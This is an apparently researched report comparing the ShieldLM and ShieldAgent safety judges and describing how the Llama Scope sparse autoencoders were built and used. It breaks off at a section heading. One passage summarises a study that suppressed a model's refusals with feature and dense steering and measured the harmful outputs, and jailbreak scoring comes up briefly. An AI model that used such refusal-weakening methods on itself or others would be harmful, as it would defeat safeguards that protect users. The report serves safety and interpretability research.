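Zhang and colleagues released ShieldLM in February 2024, 19 months before Qwen3Guard, and published their paper that November through EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. ShieldLM already had a "controversial" label, with strict and loose ways to resolve it. It also follows rules that a developer writes, which Qwen3Guard wasn't built to do. Yet there is far less evidence of use outside the group that made it than there is for Qwen3Guard.

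ShieldLM checks a chatbot's responses, not users' prompts. The developer's software sends it a query, the response and, optionally, a list of rules. ShieldLM returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", followed by a written explanation. It covers toxicity, bias, physical and mental harm, illegal or unethical activities, loss of privacy or property, and "sensitive topics". The last category includes politics, religion and social issues, so it is much broader than Qwen3Guard's definition of political harm. A developer can narrow it with a rule.

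### How a rule changes the verdict

The team got the idea of using rules from its pilot study, in which GPT-4 agreed with people's labels on only 65.1% of about 1,800 chatbot responses. The team examined 50 of the disagreements and judged 42% of them controversial. In such cases the right label depends on what the service's operator wants to allow, so a more accurate guard wouldn't settle them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would kill one person to save five, and it answers "Yes". With no rule, ShieldLM should return "controversial". If the developer adds a rule that a reasonable answer to a moral dilemma is not unsafe, it should return "safe". If the rule is instead that anything short of a refusal is unsafe, it should return "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues used this example to teach their annotators how to write rules, so it shows the intended behaviour rather than recorded output.

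In one recorded example, a user asks about getting away with a stabbing in Connecticut, and the chatbot replies that it depends and asks what the user would be doing with the knife. Under the rule for that test, failing to refuse doesn't by itself make a response unsafe, as long as the response gives no detailed steps for a crime. ShieldLM applied the rule and labeled the response "safe", while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labeled it "unsafe" despite receiving the same rule.

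On the team's own test set, ShieldLM followed loose rules 88.6% of the time and strict rules 93.4% of the time. GPT-4 did about as well with loose rules, at 87.1%, but followed strict ones only half the time.

A developer may supply a long list of rules, most of them irrelevant to any one response. To prepare ShieldLM for this, the team mixed unrelated rules into about half of its training examples.

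### How the team made the training data

The dataset has 14,387 query-response pairs, 13,252 for training and 1,135 for testing. The training set is 57% Chinese and 43% English. The team took queries from two published collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and collected responses from 14 chat models, including ChatGPT and early versions of Qwen.

Crowd workers in China labelled the responses. When they judged a response controversial, they also wrote a strict rule under which it would be unsafe and a loose rule under which it would be safe. Three workers labelled each test example, with about 78% agreement, and the team reviewed the disagreements. Only one worker labelled each training example, so other workers would probably have disagreed with some of those labels.

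The total of 14,387 probably counts some responses more than once. The training set has 5,862 safe and 6,242 unsafe examples, which leaves 1,148 controversial ones. It also has 2,297 examples with rules, almost exactly twice the number of controversial ones. These numbers fit a set in which each controversial response appears once alone, once with its strict rule and once with its loose rule. If the test set follows the same pattern, the dataset has about 12,000 distinct responses.

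GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The team gave it the human label and any rule, and asked for an explanation that matched them. They checked 200 of these explanations and found 94.5% reasonable. Training without the explanations lowered the accuracy of the verdicts by 3.7 to 5.3 points on the four test sets.

ShieldLM writes its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation is a justification after the fact and may not reveal what caused the verdict. When the team reversed the order, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 15.6 points. Developers who need only the verdict can save time by stopping the output after a few tokens.

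The team released four versions, all built on Chinese base models: ChatGLM3 (6 billion parameters), InternLM2 (7 billion), Baichuan2 (13 billion) and Qwen-14B-Chat (14 billion). They also trained experimental versions on Meta's Llama 3 and on a model from the French company Mistral. These averaged 79.8% and 79.1% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the Qwen version. Releasing one of them would have given users who avoid Chinese base models an alternative that was about two percentage points less accurate.

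### Results on four test sets in 2024

The main results are for the 14B version, which Zhang and colleagues compared with GPT-4, Meta's Llama Guard 2, Google's Perspective API (which scores text for toxicity) and several other systems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the three pre-existing test sets, the team wrote extra rules for handling controversial cases, and the table includes scores without those rules.

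| Model | Team's own test set | Red Team | Implicit Toxicity | DiaSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM 14B | 89.3 | 85.0 | 80.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldLM 14B, no extra rules | – | 76.8 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4, no extra rules | – | 82.0 | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 61.5 |
| Perspective API | 51.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 55.8 |

ShieldLM led on all four sets and also had the highest F1 on unsafe responses on each, ranging from 66.4 on DiaSafety to 89.8 on the team's own set. GPT-4 scored between 58.6 and 80.7, Llama Guard 2 between 30.2 and 64.1, and the Perspective API between 14.1 and 34.7.

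The comparison between ShieldLM and GPT-4 is the fairest because both models received the same rules. Llama Guard 2 received only a lightly adapted policy. The Perspective API received the response without the query, so it could not detect a "yes" that agreed to something harmful.

ShieldLM's lead is less secure on data from other sources. Some of its authors had helped create Implicit Toxicity and DiaSafety, so Red Team, from the American company Anthropic, is the only set from an unconnected group. On Red Team, ShieldLM beat GPT-4 by 2.3 points with the extra rules and trailed by 5.2 without them. All three rules for Red Team describe responses the guard should not flag, so ShieldLM's default standard was probably too strict for that set.

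No published test comparing ShieldLM with newer guards turned up. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced an American guard four months after ShieldLM, allows a rough comparison because it tested GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, as the ShieldLM paper did. On five public benchmarks, WildGuard averaged an F1 of 86.1, GPT-4 84.6 and Llama Guard 2 77.0. ShieldLM and WildGuard therefore each narrowly beat GPT-4 and clearly beat Llama Guard 2 in their own makers' tests. But these WildGuard scores are for labelling prompts, so they don't show which guard labels responses better.

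### Using ShieldLM to score a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues also tried ShieldLM as a safety judge. They collected responses from ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese chat model, to 420 Chinese prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People and four models judged the responses under a loose set of eight rules and again under a strict set. One strict rule treats any subjective judgement about politics or public figures as unsafe, while the loose version allows such responses if they are free of negative content and bias.

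| Judge | Rated safe, loose rules (%) | Rated safe, strict rules (%) | F1 on unsafe, loose | F1 on unsafe, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2 | 74.3 | – | – |
| ShieldLM 14B | 88.8 | 78.1 | 63.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 35.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.9 | 52.3 | 32.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 97.1 | 54.0 | 30.2 | 37.2 |

Under the loose rules, GPT-3.5's count of unsafe responses was closest to the human count, but its F1 of 32.9 means it mostly flagged the wrong responses. ShieldLM was much better at identifying the responses people had rated unsafe. But people rated only about 41 responses unsafe under these rules, so the F1 scores are based on few cases.

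A judge that accepts rules would suit researchers whose definition of harm differs from the usual one. On the project's GitHub page, Zhang and colleagues recommend ShieldLM for this kind of work, including for measuring how often jailbreaks succeed. They report that it was about 93% accurate on 1,200 jailbreak examples.

### Little sign of outside use

About ten searches found no outside paper, Chinese or Western, that tests ShieldLM as a baseline, uses it as a judge or builds on its customisable rules. The searches didn't cover every paper that cites ShieldLM, so some uses probably exist, but they aren't prominent.

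Even the Chinese team behind Qwen3Guard, which has a similar design, left ShieldLM out when comparing its guard with five families of rivals. *OpenGuardrails* repeats much of that comparison, so it omits ShieldLM too. Chu and colleagues needed guards that could handle Mandarin, but they tested only Qwen3Guard and four American models.

The last recorded download counts, from April 2025, were low. On Hugging Face, the most accurate version, *ShieldLM-14B-qwen*, had 53 downloads in the previous month, and the Baichuan2 version, *ShieldLM 13B baichuan2*, had 21. Both were posted by thu-coai, the Tsinghua group's account. None of the hosting companies that Hugging Face works with offered either version.

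Llama Guard 4, which is about the same size as the 14B version of ShieldLM, had more than 1,400 times as many monthly downloads a year later. Timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

The only trace of anyone in the West distributing ShieldLM is a compressed copy of the Baichuan2 version. In *ShieldLM 13B baichuan2 GGUF*, a volunteer called mradermacher credits the servers of nethype GmbH, whose name indicates a company in a German-speaking country. The volunteer converts other people's models on request, so the copy may not reflect any special interest in ShieldLM. In January 2025, it had one recorded download in the previous month.

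### Possible reasons for the low use

No researcher appears to have explained in print why they passed over ShieldLM, so the reasons have to be inferred. One well-supported reason is that it labels only responses. It wouldn't have suited the English tables in *OpenGuardrails* that omit it or the Taiwanese study by Chu and colleagues, because both are for prompts.

As of November 2025, the project's GitHub page had no news after 25 June 2024, when Zhang and colleagues published some of the training data and added results for Llama Guard 2. The files for the smallest version, thu-coai's *ShieldLM-6B-chatglm3*, were last changed one day after their upload in February 2024, at least as of that October.

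ShieldLM has not been updated, so it still depends on base models from 2023 and early 2024. Wu and colleagues found that a guard's quality depends on the size and ability of its base model, which suggests that ShieldLM would now trail newer guards. Its training set also had about one-ninetieth as many examples as Qwen3Guard's. The team limited those examples to 1,536 tokens, which is probably another handicap because reasoning models often write far more than that. ShieldLM has probably aged badly, but a direct test would be needed to confirm it.

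Retraining ShieldLM on a newer model would take little compute, since the original training took about nine hours on four graphics processors. The team has published its training code but only 4,000 of the examples, and anyone who wants the rest must email the lead author. The limited data release may help explain why no updated version from outside the group has surfaced. It can't explain the low download counts, because people can run the existing model without the training data.

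The team also says on GitHub that it developed ShieldLM for research, and it asks anyone using the model for other purposes to follow the licences of the base models. That might discourage companies, but it can't explain the model's absence from research papers.

Competition from other customisable guards, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, is a plausible reason from 2025 onwards. *SafetyAnalyst*, also from 2025, describes a system that lists the likely harms and benefits of answering a prompt and combines them using 28 adjustable weights. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting guards to new policies, includes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma among its baselines.

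These rivals came too late to explain ShieldLM's reception in its first year. At that time, researchers who wanted custom rules could write them into a GPT-4 prompt. With the extra rules, GPT-4 averaged 74.8% on the three existing test sets and ShieldLM averaged 79.0%. Many researchers would probably accept a score about four points lower to avoid installing and running a 14-billion-parameter model.

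### ShieldAgent, the group's judge for AI agents

In February 2025, the Tsinghua group released ShieldAgent, which judges what an AI agent did instead of what a chatbot wrote. It reads a record of the agent's work, including any use of tools such as e-mail or a file system, and returns a verdict with an explanation. The group used much the same method as before, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 records with human labels and explanations written by GPT-4o. The download page, thu-coai's *ShieldAgent*, reports 91.5% accuracy on 200 test records, against 75.5% for GPT-4o.

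ShieldAgent has a clearer record of Western use than ShieldLM, though a short one. Featherless, an apparently American host that also runs Qwen3Guard, lists it as ready to use (*thu-coai/ShieldAgent*, 2025). Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested it as a baseline in *AgentAuditor*. Their team is partly Western, with members at KTH in Sweden, the University of Sydney and the University of Illinois, as well as at institutions in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

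AgentAuditor is a method that shows a chat model worked examples of similar cases before it judges a new one. The researchers tested it on R-Judge, an existing set of agent records, and on new sets that they compiled and labelled. The table gives F1 scores on R-Judge and two of the new sets:

| Judge | R-Judge | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent 7B | 83.7 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
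| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8 | 73.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 62.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82.3 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| The same Gemini model with AgentAuditor | 96.3 | 93.2 | 91.6 |

ShieldAgent beat Llama Guard 3 and much larger American chat models used without help. It may have had an advantage on the new sets, because Luo and colleagues took some of the records from Agent-SafetyBench, the Tsinghua group's own agent benchmark. Its lead was smaller on R-Judge, a separate benchmark. ShieldAgent's accuracy ranged from 76% to 85% across the researchers' five test sets, below the 91.5% its makers report on their own test.

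Further uses are hard to count because an unrelated system is also called ShieldAgent. *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a guard that checks an agent's actions against explicit safety policies. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces another guard for agents, lists a "ShieldAgent" among its baselines without specifying which. It is probably the Tsinghua model, since *AgentDoG* reports 81.0% accuracy for it on R-Judge, close to the 81.4% in Luo and colleagues' test. Qwen3Guard got 40.6% on the same benchmark, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so a guard for chat is a poor substitute for one that can judge agents. *AgentDoG* doesn't count as Western uptake because its authors' affiliations are unconfirmed.

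Searches for this report found no Western paper that relies on ShieldAgent as its judge. Two recent agent-safety benchmarks, whose authors' countries are also unconfirmed, use OpenAI's general models instead. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses GPT-4o and compares its verdicts with those of human experts on 250 tasks, while *Risky-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-4.1. Both give the judge criteria written for each task or type of violation. A general chat model can easily work from such criteria, but ShieldAgent was trained to work from a fixed set of instructions and may not follow new ones as reliably.

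## How were the Llama Scope autoencoders built, and how well do they work?

Llama Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that He and colleagues trained on every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. At the three layers they charted in detail, the SAEs fail to reproduce roughly a quarter to a third of the model's activity, which isn't unusual for SAEs. About nine in ten of the features the researchers checked have at least a loose theme.

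### How a Top-K autoencoder works

An SAE converts the model's list of 4,096 numbers for a token into strengths for a much larger set of features, then tries to rebuild the list from only a few of them. Llama Scope uses a design from OpenAI known as Top-K, which has three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z &= \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) && \text{(encode)}\\
f &= \mathrm{TopK}(z) && \text{(keep the } K \text{ largest)}\\
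\hat{x} &= W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} && \text{(decode)}
\end{aligned}
$$

- $x$ is the list of numbers from the model.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights with one row per feature, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one offset per feature. Multiplying $x$ by a feature's row and adding its offset gives the feature's score. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and $z$ is the resulting list of scores.
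- TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives $f$. Llama Scope uses $K = 50$.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, as long as $x$. This column is the feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by the feature's strength in $f$, adds up the results and adds a fixed list, $b_{\text{dec}}$.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the squared error as small as possible over many texts:

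$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

For example, suppose the model's list has three numbers, $x = (4, 1, 3)$, and the SAE has five features with $K = 2$. To keep the arithmetic short, all offsets are zero and each feature's encoder row equals its decoder column.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After ReLU | After keeping the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
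| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 3), and the squared error is 1. If feature B stood for medicine, the SAE would have lost a faint medical element in the text. Setting $K$ to 3 would make this reconstruction perfect, but a person would then have to interpret three features instead of two.

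Nobody specifies what the features should mean. Because the SAE can use only a few at a time, training favours directions that each account for a lot of the model's activity, and these often match recognisable concepts. Older SAEs instead limit the number of active features by adding a penalty to $L$ that grows with the features' total strength. This penalty also makes the features weaker than they should be, which Top-K avoids.

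### What the release contains

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. He and colleagues trained SAEs at four positions in each layer:

| Code | Position | What the SAE produces |
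|---|---|---|
| R | Residual stream | A copy of the running list at the end of the layer |
| A | Attention output | A copy of what the attention block adds |
| M | MLP output | A copy of what the MLP adds |
| TC | Transcoder | A prediction of the MLP's output from its input |

*Llama Scope* trained two SAEs at each of four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, one with 32,768 features (32K) and one with 131,072 (128K). The resulting 256 SAEs have about 21 million features in total. They include 64 transcoders, which aren't strictly autoencoders because they don't reproduce their own input. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one part of the model produce features in another. *Qwen-Scope*, which also uses Top-K, covers only the residual stream.

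The training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection that includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope on private data, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, so Llama Scope is easier for outsiders to reproduce.

On the download page, He and colleagues advise against using 32 of the 256 SAEs, the 128K ones for attention output, because many of their features are inactive. They had seen the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and aren't certain of the cause. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from another Alibaba team, describes a similar weakness in SAEs for a small Qwen model. At the attention output, SAEs with 65K features preserved the model's performance less consistently than those with 16K.

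### Three changes to Top-K training

The first change in Llama Scope affects which features make the top 50. Standard Top-K training resets every decoder column to length 1 after each batch of data. Llama Scope lets the lengths vary and ranks features by score times column length, which is the amount a feature adds to the reconstruction. So a feature with a score of 2 and a column of length 3 outranks one with a score of 4 and a column of length 1. In the paper's comparison, the standard method explained at least five percentage points less of the model's activity. But He and colleagues suspect a bug in their version of the standard method, so the benefit is unproven.

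After training, the team also replaced the top-50 rule with a threshold. Under the top-50 rule, a feature can drop out merely because 50 others are stronger. The threshold keeps every feature above a certain strength, and the team set it so that 50 features are active on average. A complicated passage can therefore activate more than 50, and a simple one fewer. The switch had almost no effect on reconstruction quality, and it lets researchers compute one feature without computing the others.

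The last change was to start training with 4,096 active features and reduce the number to 50 over the first 10% of the run. Without this, many features stayed inactive until about a third of the way through. Both versions ended with the same error, but the gradual one reached it faster, so the change saves computing time but doesn't improve the finished SAE.

### How much the reconstruction loses

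He and colleagues tested the SAEs on 50 million tokens of text that they had kept out of training. They measured reconstruction quality as explained variance:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

In the small example above, explained variance is 1 − 1/26, or 96%. Real SAEs do much worse, with explained variance between about 64% and 76% in the charts for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23. In the same charts, SAEs of the older design needed up to about 150 active features to do as well as Top-K SAEs did with about 50. The 128K SAEs reconstructed the activity better than the 32K ones with the same number of active features.

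To test how much the missing part matters, the team replaced the model's real activity with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. They then measured the change in the model's loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the 128K SAE at layer 15, the loss rose by 0.162, which means the model gave the correct token about 15% less probability on (geometric) average.

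The damage depends on the layer. The charts show increases of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 at layer 7 and 0.3 to 0.5 at layer 23, even though explained variance was slightly higher at layer 23. A small error can evidently do a lot of harm if it affects something the model is about to use, so explained variance alone is a poor guide to whether a reconstruction is reliable.

Other SAEs lose similar amounts. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that a different set of SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B explains 77.6% of variance with about 69 active features. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) gives a reconstruction error of about 34% for one layer of Qwen-Scope and about 14% for Google's newer Gemma Scope 2. These papers used different texts, and two of the three SAE collections are for other base models, so the numbers aren't comparable enough to rank the collections. Gemma Scope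 2's result suggests that SAEs don't have to lose a quarter or more.

The formulas differ between papers too. He and colleagues compare the error with the total size of the activity. Many others compare it with the error from always guessing the average activity, which is a harder baseline to beat, so the same SAE can get a higher percentage from He and colleagues' formula.

Results can also be much worse on particular kinds of text. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) tested MLP SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope on the names of about 20,000 people, places and other subjects. The SAEs explained an average of only 48.8% of the variance, measured against the harder baseline. This average covers three models, so Llama Scope's own score may be higher or lower. Still, a researcher studying how Llama stores facts about people should measure the error on names before trusting the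 features.

### Whether people can interpret the features

To check whether the features have clear meanings, He and colleagues drew 128 at random from each of six SAEs, three Top-K and three of the older design. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 passages that most strongly activated each feature, and had it describe the feature and rate it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The two designs scored about the same, so having fewer active features didn't make each one harder to interpret.

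The researchers also read some of the passages themselves and found that about 10% of the features made no sense. The other 90% may not all match single, clear concepts, because a score of 2 requires only a broad theme and the team didn't try to separate scores of 2 to 5 by hand. One layer-12 feature on Neuronpedia has the automatic label "references to safety concerns and product evaluations". This could be one concept, such as product safety reviews, or two that the SAE has merged.

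The ratings also cover only each feature's strongest activations. A feature that responds strongly to hurricanes might respond weakly to many other kinds of text, and this test wouldn't reveal it. Anyone using a feature as an alarm should check the weak activations too, since false alarms are likely to come from them.

Readable features aren't necessarily useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help detect concepts in a model's activity under difficult conditions, such as few examples or unreliable labels. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. This is a limit of SAEs in general, so it's no reason to prefer an American collection to Llama Scope.

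### Transfer to longer texts and to the chat model

He and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations from the base version of Llama, which continues a given text, using passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Many people who download the SAEs want to study long documents or the instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to answer requests. If the SAEs worked only under their training conditions, these users would have to train their own.

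The team tested longer texts using 166 documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error at layer 15 was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The error had levelled off by that point. This is a modest loss for texts eight times as long as any in training, but the team tested only one layer and nothing longer than 8,192 tokens.

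To test the SAEs on the instruction-tuned model, the researchers ran 4,000 real chat histories through it and applied all 64 residual-stream SAEs. The SAEs worked about as well as on the base model, except at the final layer, 31. At layer 15, replacing the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 in the base model. The researchers warn that this smaller increase doesn't mean the SAEs fit the instruction-tuned model better, because predicting chat text may be less sensitive to small errors.

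The test doesn't cover the attention, MLP and transcoder files, which make up three-quarters of the suite. It also doesn't show that each feature means the same thing in both models. For instance, a feature for "refusing a request" could behave differently after Meta trained the model to refuse.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Kissane and colleagues had already reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) that SAEs from the middle layers worked on both the base and chat versions of a Mistral model and a small Qwen model, but not of Google's first Gemma 2B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs for language models that generate text by gradually filling in blanks also transferred at every layer tested except the deepest.

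A recent test of Qwen-Scope found that an SAE reconstructed the last layer poorly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the last-layer SAE for the Qwen3-1.7B base model to the instruction-tuned version, and it explained only 50% of the variance. An earlier check had given 82%, but the researchers had accidentally used activity from a different layer. Even so, changing the selected features altered the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tested. An SAE can therefore miss half of the variance and still contain the few features a study needs, but researchers need an experiment like this one to confirm that it does.

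The Llama Scope autoencoders for the middle residual-stream layers are the safest choice for work on the instruction-tuned model. Anyone who needs layer 31, or a position the team didn't test, should first measure the error on their own texts.

### Feature splitting

A wider SAE often divides a broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. He and colleagues looked for it at layer 15, starting from a 32K feature that activates on major historical events, especially harmful ones. They collected the features with the most similar directions: six from the 32K Top-K SAE, six from an SAE of the older design and 24 from the 128K SAE. GPT-4o's labels for these features include wars, pandemics, climate change and the September 11 attacks.

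The 128K SAE has a feature that activates only on Brexit. The closest match in the smaller SAEs is a general feature for historical movements. He et al. conclude that wider SAEs can learn new concepts, not just common combinations of old ones. One example is weak evidence for this, since a Brexit feature might itself combine "political movement" with "Britain".

The 36 features are at least more similar to each other than chance would explain. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The least similar pair scored 0.28, while the highest score among 131,072 random directions was 0.10.

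Splitting affects how people should use the files. A researcher studying Brexit with the 32K SAE would also pick up other historical movements. A researcher studying pandemics with the 128K SAE might have to combine several features and could easily miss one. GPT-4o labeled four of the 36 features "COVID-19", and since the features come from only three SAEs, at least one SAE must have more than one feature for the disease.

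### What a public suite saves

Training even one SAE takes a lot of data. A token of text takes up about 2 bytes, but Llama's activity for that token at a single position in the model takes up about 8,000, so the activity for a billion tokens would fill roughly 8 terabytes. Large companies such as Google have saved the activity to disk before training. For a model of this size, He and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2 terabytes of storage and very fast disks.

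Their own software generates the activity during training and discards it after use. This lets researchers train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100, a graphics processor that many universities have, but the language model has to process the same text again for each new SAE at the same position.

For smaller groups, the barrier to training a similar suite is mainly the number of SAEs. The Llama Scope paper doesn't give the total computing time or the number of training tokens, but if each SAE took one day on one processor, training all 256 in sequence would take more than eight months. A 128K SAE has over a billion weights, and the full suite has about 172 billion, more than 20 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

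Other releases show how hard full coverage is. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, released an SAE for the same Llama model that covers only layer 19. An Alibaba team trained the SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* on 14 Nvidia H20 processors. Its first release for Qwen3-8B, the largest model it studied, covers only the residual stream of layers 0 to 8. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) roughly halved the compute needed for training by starting from an SAE for a smaller model.

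A researcher could train an SAE for one layer without much difficulty. But they would need SAEs at dozens of positions to follow a concept from the layer where it first appears to the layer where it changes the model's answer, and few groups would train that many for a single paper.

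## Do Western interpretability researchers use Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope?

Western researchers use both collections, but there are few confirmed cases. Two teams, one at an American university and one at an Australian university, published papers in 2026 that rely on Llama Scope. A mostly Australian team used Qwen-Scope in a paper from May 2026, a month after the collection was released. All three teams also used SAEs from Google.

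### Loading and browsing the features

To use an SAE, a researcher needs code that reads its files and applies it to the right layer of the right model. SAELens, a free code library for training and studying SAEs, does this with one command that specifies the collection and the layer. The researcher can then pass in a model's activity and get back the active features and the reconstruction. Its documentation credits Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. An older SAELens page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, names Bloom and Chanin as the maintainers.

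Llama Scope's download page links to its entry in SAELens and to the Fudan group's own library. The page for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's newest collection, also gives instructions for SAELens. Researchers can therefore run Chinese and American SAEs with nearly the same code, which makes it easy to include both in one paper.

Neuronpedia requires no code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its supporters include Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy. Visitors can look up a Llama Scope feature, read the texts that activate it most strongly and search the descriptions of other features. They can also run their own text through Llama and see which features activate. Someone looking for a feature related to medical advice could probably find candidates in a few minutes, then load the right SAE for experiments. Neuronpedia's page for one SAE, *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, gives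 the details needed for that step, such as the SAE's position in the model and its training text.

The site also hosts the Fudan group's sequel, *Llama Scope R1*, which provides SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this version of Meta's model by training it on output from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates the SAEs to February 2025. That year, visitors could browse the features and search their descriptions, but they could not run new text on the page. The *Qwen-Scope* page has the same limit.

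### A test of refusal, and a loading problem

The Australian paper, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), comes from the University of Technology Sydney. It tests whether SAE features give finer control over a model's refusals than dense steering, a simpler method that shifts the model's activity along a single direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan weakened refusal with each method and measured how often the model then gave a coherent, harmful response.

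When the team applied both methods to the same layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B and matched the size of the change to the model's activity, dense steering produced more harmful responses than the SAE method at every size, by up to 29 percentage points. The SAE method had looked more efficient when the team matched only the total size of the change, but in that comparison dense steering spread its change over every layer, while the SAE method concentrated it in one.

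Llama Scope supplied the layer-15 features for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE method kept a large advantage on that model, but the researchers compared it only with dense steering across all layers. Comparing it with dense steering at a single layer might erase that advantage too.

Luo and colleagues also had trouble loading Llama Scope. Its SAEs expect the model's activity at a particular scale and ignore any feature whose score falls below a threshold. The files contain both settings, but SAELens version 6.44.2 didn't apply them automatically. The researchers had to write these steps themselves:

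1. They rescaled the activity to an expected length of √4,096, or 64.
2. They left the first token, whose activity is unusually large, out of the statistics for that rescaling.
3. They applied the threshold, 0.3555, before reconstructing the activity.

Omitting any of these steps, they warn, gives degenerate features and experiments that nobody can interpret.

A researcher could easily miss this problem, because the code still runs without the threshold. Every feature with a positive score then stays active, so the 50 or so that should be active are mixed with many weak ones. A researcher who missed this might conclude that Llama Scope is a poor set of SAEs. A simple way to check is to count the active features on ordinary text, which should average close to 50.

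### Changing "is" to "are"

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame in the United States, addresses a problem in how researchers test features. Researchers often change a feature's strength and observe the effect on the model's output. But they can calculate the strengths for the same text in more than one way, and one calculation may seem to have a bigger effect only because it makes a bigger change.

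The team used pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, which a model should continue with "is" or "are". They picked 12 Llama Scope features that affected this choice in other sentences. For each pair, they calculated how much each feature's strength differed between the two sentences, then added the differences to the model's activity on one of them. When they used the strengths from Llama Scope's own encoder, the model switched to the other sentence's verb in 175 of 304 cases.

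The researchers then recalculated the strengths with a different method that reconstructed the activity at least as well. When they scaled the new change to the same total size as the original, 11 of the 175 switches no longer occurred and one new switch appeared. When they instead scaled it to shift the model's next-word probabilities by the same overall amount, all 304 outcomes matched the original.

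The type of scaling thus changed about 4% of the outcomes, which could matter when two methods perform similarly. Results with Gemma Scope also depended on the scaling. On 24 test cases that called for "himself" or "herself", matching the size of the change separately at each token came closest to the original. Zhang and colleagues also warn that agreement with the SAE's own encoder doesn't prove that an experiment reflects how the model works.

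### Uses by teams of unconfirmed origin

Two more papers from 2026 use Llama Scope, but their authors' affiliations are unconfirmed, so they don't count as Western uptake. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* uses features to match entries in different databases, such as table columns that hold the same kind of data. With Llama Scope's layer-15 SAE, matching by features beat matching by the model's raw activity on 13 of 14 results, and beat a stronger version of the raw-activity method on 10. Much of this success depended on giving more weight to rare features, and 13 of the 14 results were lower without that step.

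*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to what happens inside it. It uses features from Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope for five models. Each collection seems to have been chosen simply because it fitted the model under study.

### How the Western collections compare

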